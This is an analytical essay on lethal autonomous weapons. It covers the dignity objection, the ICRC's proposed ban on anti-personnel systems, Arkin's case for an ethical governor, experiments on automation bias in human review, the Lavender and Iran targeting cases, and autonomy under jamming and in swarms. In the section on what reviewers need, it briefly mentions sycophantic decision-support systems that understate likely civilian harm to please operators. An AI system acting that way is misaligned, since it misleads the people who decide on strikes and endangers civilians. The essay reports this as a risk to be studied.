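### Dignity

According to the argument from dignity, killing a person is acceptable only if someone who understands what a death is has decided on it. Machines don't understand this, so they should not make the decision, even when the killing is lawful and the victim is an enemy soldier. Heyns wrote in 2013 that a human being somewhere must "internalize" the cost of each life, and that machines should not have power over life and death because they lack both morality and mortality. He considered this overriding, since no level of technical competence can justify delegating the decision if doing so is wrong in itself. Heyns (2017) based the same conclusion on the rights to life and dignity. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* uses "digital dehumanisation" for the harm that the campaign sees as inherent in any autonomous weapon that targets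 people.

The ICRC's blog post *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes Heyns calling the use of unmanned systems to deliver force an "affront to human dignity", but he was writing about law enforcement rather than war. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort against a particular person, whereas soldiers may attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, often knowing nothing else about them.

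One objection is that an artillery shell understands nothing either, and gunners kill people they never see without deliberating about each victim. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to a later article by Sparrow, argues that the moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Heyns's defenders can answer that the gunner has at least decided to shell that place at that moment, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the victim, place and time after the last human act. The landmine is a closer comparison because its victim and the time of the explosion are also settled after the last human act. Heyns claims that concern about machines having power over life and death was among the reasons for banning landmines. The ICRC attributes the ban to their indiscriminate effects, a reason based on how many civilians they maimed rather than on what a mine can understand.

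People in danger may also care more about surviving than about whether a human or a machine chooses whom to kill. If soldiers would kill ten bystanders in a town and a machine would kill eight, using the machine would save two people. It would be strange to say that respect for those two people's dignity required sending the soldiers.

The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds that violations of dignity would often be invisible in practice. This is a weak objection, because a person can be wronged without finding out. The article also calls dignity a distinctly Western and individualistic concept, and notes that China's submissions to the GGE omitted it but included essentially all of the ICRC's other objections. However, Heyns's 2017 article emphasises the concept of a "dignified life" in the African human rights system, so dignity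 has support outside the West.

Heyns makes a related argument that does not depend on what machines understand. The law of war sets a minimum standard, and human soldiers sometimes exceed it by sparing an enemy they could lawfully kill. A force of machines that met the standard but never exceeded it would remove that possibility. This version seems more persuasive, because people who might have been spared would die. But it also makes the argument partly empirical, since engineers could build in more restraint than the law requires if their government asked for it.

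### Weapons that target people

The ICRC argues that states should ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons because it is difficult to recognise who is protected, especially among soldiers who may be wounded, sick or surrendering. Their status depends on intentions and context, which a target profile is unlikely to capture, and it can change within seconds. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine using such a weapon in realistic combat without a significant risk of unlawful killing.

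Surrender can be hard to recognise, partly because the law does not prescribe a single way to do it. States including Belgium, Cameroon and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may look to a sensor like one lifting a rifle to fire. Wounded people may lie still, wave incoherently in pain, or crawl towards the enemy for medical care. The ICRC warns that an army using many weapons that could recognise neither surrender nor injury might leave no survivors. That could violate the ancient prohibition on denying quarter.

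A machine could misread surrender even in places where there should be hardly any civilians. Heyns's report mentions guard robots in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, which detect people by infrared. Human operators control them, but they also have an automatic mode. A soldier who wants to defect may well be there, and he would approach the robot on foot, just as an attacker would. People also misread surrender, especially when they are frightened, and this would matter a great deal in defence of autonomous weapons if someone had shown that a machine misreads it less often.

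The ICRC's August 2026 working paper gives further reasons unrelated to recognition. Police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them. The ICRC also argues that a ban works best before a weapon is widely used, and that armed forces today use autonomous weapons against objects, not people.

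The paper proposes banning LAWS that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and those whose target profiles represent people. The ban would not cover a weapon that targets tanks, even though tanks have crews. This exclusion makes sense if the aim is to prevent mistakes, because tanks are much easier to identify than surrendering soldiers, but it makes less sense if the aim is to protect dignity, because the crew would still die without anyone having chosen them as targets.

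### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose research the US Army has helped to fund, thinks that most of this debate compares machines with an ideal soldier. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he examines how real soldiers behave, relying mainly on a 2006 report from the Surgeon General's Office on US soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. About 17% thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. Asked whether they would turn in a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely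 to mistreat noncombatants.

Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal human beings to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even with training. A machine need not feel fear, anger or a desire for revenge. It need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. Arkin cites the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also record and report their crimes, and its presence might deter some crimes.

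To put this into practice, Arkin proposed an "ethical governor". Engineers would translate the law of war and the rules of engagement into constraints, and the governor would block any action that violated them. His laboratory tested a prototype in simulation, work he described as "baby-steps".

Arkin argues in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that if robots can comply with the law better than soldiers can, using them saves innocent lives and may be a moral imperative. He notes that Human Rights Watch made a similar argument for using precision-guided bombs in cities, and he thinks this contradicts its call to ban autonomous weapons before research has shown whether they could protect civilians. When people object that war is an inherently human endeavour, he replies that atrocities are too. Even Heyns acknowledged that robots do not rape, and that there could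 be an obligation to use them if they complied with the law better than humans do.

Arkin expects robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow, well-defined situations, alongside human troops and in wars between states, and "not soon and not easily". He calls recognising people who are out of the fight a profound technological challenge. He also thinks a human must always bear responsibility for the weapon, and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

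The argument's logic is strong, because few people would defend a rule that they knew would kill more civilians, but its evidence is weaker. The survey records what troops said about their attitudes and conduct, much of it short of killing, and there are no comparable figures for machines. It therefore shows that soldiers could behave much better, but not that robots would. A robot's lack of anger would also remove only some of the causes of atrocities. Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians includes ethnic cleansing, collective punishment and strategic advantage, which are often matters of policy. A robot would carry out such a policy efficiently unless its governor could refuse the order, and Arkin mentions that armed forces may be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse.

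Heyns adds that fewer deaths in each war could still mean more deaths overall if governments went to war more readily. Sparrow makes a more philosophical objection in *Robots and respect*, the article that prompted the 2016 response. He argues that Arkin's standard of doing better than people typically do relies on a controversial and essentially consequentialist view of ethics, one based on results. Someone who thinks that each civilian has a right not to be attacked will not accept a lower rate of violations as sufficient. This is a fair criticism of the claim that such robots would be ethical, but it is less effective against the claim that they would be preferable to soldiers who violate the same right more often.

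Asaro has the most practical answer. If a machine were better than a person at telling civilians from combatants, it could advise a person, who would then decide. Operating weapons remotely already keeps soldiers out of danger, which removes much of the fear that Arkin blames for bad decisions, without automating the choice. Together, these measures would provide most of the benefit of automation, as long as the person had time to consider the advice and did not wrongly overrule it too often.

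### If machines were perfect

Some of these arguments would fail if autonomous weapons performed perfectly. Human Rights Watch has argued that fully autonomous weapons would be unlikely to comply reliably with the law because programmers find it difficult to give machines reason and judgement. Advances in AI can weaken that prediction. Similarly, a weapon that always recognised surrendering and wounded soldiers would resolve the ICRC's concern about them. But the ICRC's worry about misuse would become more serious, because a weapon that finds people reliably is more useful to a government that wants to hunt its opponents.

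Proportionality is a harder case because there may be no agreed set of correct answers to test a machine against. Engineers can test whether a weapon recognises a tank, but reasonable commanders disagree about how many civilian deaths would be justified by destroying a bridge. A machine could match the average of their answers without anyone being able to show that the average was right. Asaro's claim that the law requires a person to deliberate does not depend on whether the machine's answer is right.

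A perfect machine would largely close the responsibility gap, because it would commit no war crimes and the commander who launched it could take responsibility for the lawful deaths. The gap is most serious for machines that are good enough for armed forces to trust but still kill people unlawfully.

The dignity argument still stands, as does a related argument by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser that machines cannot act for the right reasons, which the article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* sets out and rejects. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Asaro quotes, found such objections difficult to address because they end in a principle that "one either accepts or does not". Heyns treats the principle as overriding, but one can accept it without doing so. A death that no person chose may well be worse than one that somebody chose, but not so much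 worse that avoiding it would justify letting several more people die.

Until someone shows that a machine spares more people than soldiers do, concern for dignity and concern about mistakes both favour having a person decide whether to use a weapon against people. Any conflict between the two concerns remains hypothetical until then. The case for human control is much weaker for a weapon that shoots down missiles over an empty sea, because nobody is there to be killed.

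## Does a human in the loop prevent wrongful strikes?

Requiring a person to approve each attack protects civilians only if that person rejects bad proposals more often than good ones. Two common failures are automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how often automation bias occurs, although much of the writing on military AI assumes that it will lead officers to approve whatever the system proposes.

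### What a reviewer has to catch

Suppose a decision-support system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer with enough time catches 80 of the errors, leaving 20 wrongful strikes, while a rushed reviewer catches 10, leaving 90. In both cases the force could truthfully say that a human had approved every strike. These numbers are illustrative and assume that neither reviewer rejects a correct proposal.

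| Review | Wrongful strikes | Correct strikes | Share of strikes that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Rushed reviewer | 90 | 900 | 9.1% |
| Reviewer with time | 20 | 900 | 2.2% |
| Reviewer who rejects half of the proposals at random | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Rushed reviewer, better machine (20 errors in 1,000) | 18 | 980 | 1.8% |

Distrust alone does little to prevent wrongful strikes. A reviewer who distrusts the machine but can't tell good proposals from bad ones may reject half of all proposals at random. If 100 of 1,000 proposed strikes are wrong, this cuts the number of wrongful strikes to 50, but each remaining strike is as likely to be wrong as before. If the commander still wants 900 correct strikes and asks for another 1,000 proposals, the number of wrongful strikes returns to 100.

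Better software can achieve as much as better review. If engineers cut the machine's errors from 100 to 20, even the rushed reviewer lets only 18 through. But a more reliable machine may make its reviewers less watchful, because someone who has approved hundreds of good proposals in a row has little reason to expect a bad one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

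### When people give way to a machine

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which volunteers played a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking the people in each image as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, which participants did not know, and contradicted them half of the time.

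When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 66.7% in the second (423 participants). In the first experiment, their initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is below chance. The researchers had reminded all participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it was fallible.

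Giving way to the robot could be reasonable when participants barely remembered what they had seen and the robot seemed competent. Those who changed their answers had rated their confidence at only about 50 out of 100, and nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right. Participants gave way less often when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies, which suggests some reluctance to kill on the robot's advice. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for further studies with soldiers and other trained people.

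*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task closer to an analyst's work and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's features whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, correct or incorrect at random, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. In most rounds they could change their answer.

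People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their predicted chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

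In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the AI is wrong, cadets follow it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The cadets therefore resisted most of the bad advice, which is some of the best evidence that a trained person can catch a machine's error.

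The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion a much bigger problem than bias, but that figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues counted a rejection whenever someone did not switch after correct advice. They describe limiting the analysis to cases where the AI had contradicted the first answer, but it includes 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 expected from 236 cadets, five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of receiving AI advice. The analysis therefore seems to count as rejections many cases where cadets had already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change.

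### Soldiers who distrust the machine

The largest experiment on military users, which used a different method, also found aversion. Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, and two colleagues built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

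This is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But it concerns how willing people were to approve a strike, and greater caution prevents wrongful strikes efficiently only if the extra rejections are mostly of wrongful strikes. Participants may also have been more careful because researchers were watching them, as one reader wondered in response to *AI for Military Support*, a blog post on the experiment by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026). Another reader pointed to the paper's finding that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, so the result of a human check depends partly on who carries it out.

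AI advice made no detectable difference in an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. In the experiment, 81 officer cadets watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The cadets controlled a remote gun and were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films had labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of those labels were wrong.

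Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often the cadets made mistakes. The cadets made many mistakes on their own. In one set of films, they were much more likely to make a mistake when the stranger carried a camera, which meant shooting someone who posed no threat, than when he carried a rifle. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels could be inaccurate, which may have led them to ignore the labels. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

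People may trust their own observations on a question of fact and still take advice on a question of value. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which here meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed it again. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive.

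This dilemma had no correct answer, so it does not measure how well people catch errors. But it is relevant to judgements of proportionality, because many of these cadets' answers depended on the last recommendation they had received.

### Errors in real operations

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries with human operators shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn blame a cascade of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe failed, and established practice encouraged crews to leave the weapon on its automated settings. People who warn about automation bias usually have this sort of accident in mind, although missile defence also leaves a crew very little time to question what its display shows.

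Arkin cites the crew of the USS *Vincennes* as an example of people misjudging under stress. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and fired.

People can also make fatal mistakes when they have plenty of time. On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike near Kabul airport killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because American forces believed that a white Toyota was carrying a bomb. According to *Out of three or four in a room*, a military investigation suggested that people had misinterpreted the intelligence, which included eight hours of drone video. Arkin's comparison with real soldiers, not ideal ones, also applies to AI-assisted targeting, which should be compared with processes like this one.

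The best-known case of a person stopping a machine's error comes from nuclear early warning. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a satellite system's report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more missiles. Similar stories about AI-assisted targeting are hard to find, but this is weak evidence that reviewers rarely catch errors, because the public usually sees no trace of a strike that an officer cancels, whereas a wrongful strike leaves bodies and often leads to an investigation.

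### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is Israeli software that processes data on suspected militants. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, relying on Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the military had used it to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as potential targets, with very little human checking. A passage from the paper on the Israeli experiment, which a reader quotes on Schneier's blog, repeats the main allegations. It puts the number of targets at more than 37,000 in the early weeks of the campaign and mentions reports that many operators approved a target in as little as 20 seconds.

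The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. According to the legal journal *JUSTICE*, a founding principle of Israeli operations is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

These accounts are compatible on some points, since a commander can make the final decision in 20 seconds, but they disagree about whether the examination was real. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They cite later *Washington Post* reporting to argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important human decision came before any individual review, when commanders decided how sure the force had to be that someone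 was a militant. If that standard was lax, even a careful reviewer who applied it would have approved many wrongful strikes.

If reviewers spent only 20 seconds on each target, as alleged, they could have been given much longer. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 targets in about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 reviewers working 12-hour days could check them all in about a month. An army that can afford a bombing campaign can afford 100 reviewers, so checks that short would have been the result of a choice about priorities or tempo.

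### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US military has acknowledged using AI in the campaign. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" but that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026).

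Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Central Command used the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, to get information to senior commanders within minutes. They say such systems helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

Cooper's "seconds" refer to the work that AI tools speed up, not how long officers took to approve strikes. But in that assurance he didn't say how long anyone spent checking a target or how many proposals they rejected. Without those figures, we can't tell whether Central Command's reviewers were more like the careful reviewer in the example above or the rushed one. The use of AI in a campaign also doesn't prove that AI caused any particular wrongful strike. To establish that, an investigator would need to know what the software proposed, what evidence it showed and what the reviewer did with it.

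Current US policy does little to ensure that anyone collects this information. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover decision-support systems. They propose extending the directive to require human-readable records of how the software reached its recommendations, which would at least make such an investigation possible.

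### What a reviewer needs

These experiments and cases suggest that a useful reviewer needs time, independent information, training and the authority to refuse. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

Giving reviewers more time has had only a modest measured effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it did seem to make the bias more severe, because people relied more heavily on the AI's wrong answers. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both shorter time limits and more obscured aircraft, so it is unclear which mattered. Reviewers also need rest. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection,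 tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

Having independent information probably matters more. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study could check the robot's opinion only against a brief memory, and they deferred to the robot in most disagreements. In Kahn and colleagues' study, participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, and even the civilians followed wrong advice less than a fifth of the time. The tasks and samples differ too much for a precise comparison, but it makes sense that people resist bad advice better when they can check it.

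In both experiments, participants answered before they saw the machine's advice, which some researchers recommend as a safeguard. This clearly wasn't enough in the task used by Holbrook and colleagues, who suggest requiring a period of deliberation before people receive the advice, or giving it only on request. Similar measures have reduced overreliance on AI in planning healthy meals, but their effect on decisions to kill is unknown.

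Explanations from the system cannot replace independent information. In the Israeli experiment, participants approved strikes less often when the intelligence came from software than when it came from humans, and more detailed information closed this gap. According to the abstract that Schneier reproduces, it also led to more thoughtful evaluation. That is promising, but closing the gap means that participants became relatively more willing to trust the software, which is an improvement only if the software is reliable. If the explanation relies on the same faulty data as the recommendation, it may make a mistake look well supported. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn of sycophantic systems that tell operators what they want to hear, for example by understating the likely harm to civilians.

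A reviewer may also never see the best alternative. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. If the software has already filtered out the other targets, the commander has nothing to compare the recommendation with. Checking the recommendation won't reveal what is missing, so someone needs access to the underlying intelligence.

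The West Point results suggest that training helps, but they do not isolate its effect. Cadets differ from civilians in many ways besides their military education, and these cadets volunteered for course credit. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introduction to AI could even make officers' decisions worse, if it gives them enough knowledge to feel confident but not enough to recognise the system's limits. A warning alone can make people too distrustful, as it may have done with the Australian cadets who seemed to ignore correct labels as well as incorrect ones.

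The authority to refuse has the least experimental support, although it may matter most in a real headquarters. The aircraft and drone experiments did not include a superior officer demanding more targets by a deadline. War on the Rocks argues that an army's doctrine, its commanders' attitudes and the way it evaluates staff determine whether officers treat judgement as a duty or a hindrance. A reviewer who knows that each rejection will count against them has a strong reason to approve. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a specific person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI targeting, and operators to review each proposed target carefully at every stage. Accountability would give that person a reason to object, but without the authority to refuse, they would be blamed for strikes they could not stop.

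A weak check may even do harm if others believe in it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more when humans had some control over it. That trust is sensible if the control is real. But if a reviewer has 20 seconds and no independent evidence, commanders who are told there is a "human in the loop" could rely on a system they would otherwise have questioned.

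### More targets, even with careful review

Good review does not limit how many targets a system proposes, so more proposals can still lead to more wrongful strikes. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. Suppose a tenth of the proposals from each are wrong, a careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors in both cases, and the force attacks every approved target. The human-led process would then lead to 2 wrongful strikes a year, and the AI system to 365.

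Shereshevsky is more concerned about lawful strikes. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the capacity to find and attack them all. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that AI removes much of this practical limit. Each strike might pass a careful legal review and cause civilian harm that is not excessive on its own, while the campaign as a whole destroys far more than earlier armies could have.

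One proposed remedy is a stricter proportionality rule for AI-assisted strikes. The law could presume that a strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. States would have to agree on what counts as high-value, and a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. Shereshevsky admits that nobody knows whether armies would destroy much less without the software. In a war between bitter enemies, armies might attack as many targets as their analysts could find.

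## Can humans keep control when fighting is too fast or communications fail?

Careful human review takes time, and a weapon that waits for approval needs a working link to the reviewer. An enemy can take away both, and the strongest military case for removing people from the loop rests on this. If one force's weapons wait for human approval and the other's don't, the force that waits will lose soldiers it could have saved. The argument requires only that machines decide faster than people, not better. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide badly but quickly.

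Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, repeated Work's question in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast 80,000 Hours. He expects strong competitive pressure to take people out of the loop in at least some situations, although he says senior American officers want to keep them in it. Because the argument is about delay, it applies only to steps where waiting for a person delays the attack. Fast missiles, jamming and large swarms affect different steps.

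### Incoming missiles

Suppose a missile flying at 800 metres per second comes over the horizon 24 kilometres from a warship. It will arrive in 30 seconds. If the ship's interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it at a safe distance, the crew has 15 seconds to detect the missile, identify it and fire. With four missiles coming from different directions, that leaves less than 4 seconds for each. (These figures are illustrative.)

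Everything from identification to firing may therefore have to be automatic. US Navy ships have a mode for this, which people must switch on. Before an attack, the crew can decide whether the danger justifies using it, which directions it should cover, and what speed, height and course an object must have to count as a threat. A supervisor may still be able to stop an engagement, but when there are 4 seconds to do so, the crew exercises most of its control through the earlier choices.

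Scharre says that armed forces have seldom used such systems in automatic mode in actual conflicts. The small number of known accidents, such as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, is therefore only limited evidence that they are safe.

The case for acting without a human decision is much weaker for offensive weapons. A force that plans to bomb a bridge can usually choose when to attack, unlike one defending against an incoming missile. Some targets disappear quickly, such as a rocket launcher that fires and drives away, but that normally leaves minutes rather than seconds, which is enough time for a person to decide if the evidence is ready.

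Even in defence, a force can automate the urgent step and still have a person approve the target. Varenikova (2026), reporting for the *New York Times*, describes Ukrainian drones that intercept Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia uses. Human pilots flew the first interceptors in August 2025. Since that November, interceptors have made dozens of strikes with AI guidance in the last stage of flight. A possible next step is to launch interceptors automatically when radar detects an attack. A person could still confirm the target while the interceptor was on its way.

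### Jamming in Ukraine

A drone flown by radio can miss because enemy jammers cut the signal just before impact. In figures given to Reuters in 2024 and repeated by The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official said most units were hitting their targets only 30% to 50% of the time with first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Some new pilots hit as little as 10% of the time. The low rates were mainly due to jamming, and the official predicted that AI could raise the rate to about 80%.

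In March 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by the analyst Kateryna Bondar that Ukraine wanted at least half the drones it bought that year to have AI guidance, up from 0.5%. It also reported that drones with AI guidance were three or four times as likely to hit as remote-controlled ones. That can't be true for every unit, because a unit that already hits 50% of the time can't triple its hit rate. A unit that hits 30% to 50% of the time would improve by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 if it reached 80%. Larger gains are plausible for new pilots or where jamming is heavy.

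Pilots' accounts of AI guidance vary. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex said a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent Russian tank would have been impossible without it. A pilot named Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles moving over uneven ground. He expected more use of drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. A cable limits where a drone can fly, but it can let an army hit a target despite jamming without giving up human control.

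When a drone locks onto a vehicle the pilot has marked, only the tracking and the final dive have to be automatic. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, noted in June 2025 that such drones generally still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Litnarovych (2026) describes software that takes over for the last several hundred metres. If the link fails in those few seconds, the pilot loses only the chance to call off the strike.

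The Hornet, an American-made loitering munition, automates more than the last few seconds. Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (May 2026) described Hornets autonomously hunting supply trucks up to 100 miles behind the front. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months, and that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Janes says the Hornet's optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. If that is right, the Hornet is a LAWS under the capability-based reading that the GGE's chair gave in September, even if a person confirms every truck as a target while the link works.

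If the link fails far behind the front before anyone has chosen a truck, either the software selects one or the Hornet does not attack. People can still decide beforehand which road it should search, at what hours and for which kinds of vehicle. This could work well on a road where recent reconnaissance has found only military convoys, but it would work badly on one that farmers also use.

A software update that lets drones search for their own targets could spread quickly. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes stand-alone navigation and target-recognition software that manufacturers can fit to many different drones.

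### Swarms

Scharre distinguishes 10,000 drones that each look for a target separately from a swarm of 10,000 that cooperate, for example by attacking from several directions at once or repairing gaps in their communications network. Armies divide soldiers into squads, platoons and companies because no commander could give orders directly to 10,000 people. Software has no such limit, so a swarm might react faster and coordinate on a larger scale than any human organisation. In October 2025 he said most drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled and did not cooperate, and that he expected swarm warfare to take several decades to develop.

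In a large swarm, software has to handle flying, avoiding collisions and dividing up the search, because having one operator per drone would defeat the purpose of a swarm. Approving targets is a separate task that requires far fewer people than one per drone. Suppose 200 drones each propose a target every ten minutes, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check one. The swarm produces 20 proposals a minute and each reviewer can handle 2, so 10 reviewers could keep up. At the same rate, 10,000 drones would need 500 reviewers, which is a lot of people but not an absurd number for a force that size.

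The calculation assumes that proposals arrive evenly. If all 200 drones found targets within the same minute, checking them all in that minute would take 100 reviewers. This could happen at the most important moment of a battle, because a swarm's main advantage is attacking from many directions at once. Thirty seconds is also very little time for a difficult judgement about civilians, and a single interface for directing the whole swarm would not make that judgement quicker.

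Scharre compares people's likely role in such a battle to that of a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general instructions but can't intervene in each play. Before the battle, a commander can still set the area, the types of target, the maximum number of attacks and the conditions for stopping. In Roff and Moyes's terms, this is control over the operation but not over each attack, unless every drone has orders to attack only targets that people have already examined.

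### What limits on autonomy cost

Boulanin and colleagues suggested stricter limits on a weapon's targets, area or time of operation when supervision is unreliable. Each limit makes the weapon less useful militarily, and how much less depends on the weapon's task.

A boundary may let targets escape. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can cross an area 5 kilometres wide in five minutes, and an enemy who locates the boundary can park just beyond it. Time limits reduce how much each munition can search. If a weapon could search for two hours but a commander allows it only half an hour, the force needs four flights for the same coverage. In return, people get three more chances to check the area.

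Militaries can also program a weapon to abort if it loses contact, but an enemy could then stop an attack just by jamming the signal. The seriousness of this problem depends on whether the rule applies after a person has chosen the target.

Suppose a force sends out 100 drones. For 40 of them, the communications link lasts throughout the attack. For another 30, it fails before a person has chosen a target, and for the other 30 it fails afterward. Suppose also that each drone that continues has an 80% chance of hitting something.

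| What a drone does if the link fails | Drones that attack | Expected hits | Hits on targets no person chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continues | 100 | 80 | 24 |
| Continues only if a person has chosen its target | 70 | 56 | 0 |
| Always aborts | 40 | 32 | 0 |

In this example, requiring a person to choose every target eliminates 24 of the 80 hits, or 30%. Aborting every attack that loses its link eliminates 60%. The middle rule is therefore a reasonable compromise where drones have to attack among civilians, though the enemy could increase the loss by jamming earlier in the flight. Some of the lost hits may be recovered if the drones can return and fly again.

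Aborting is the wrong default for a ship's missile defence, because doing nothing may kill the crew. It makes more sense to limit how long the automatic mode can run and to set strict conditions for what counts as a missile.

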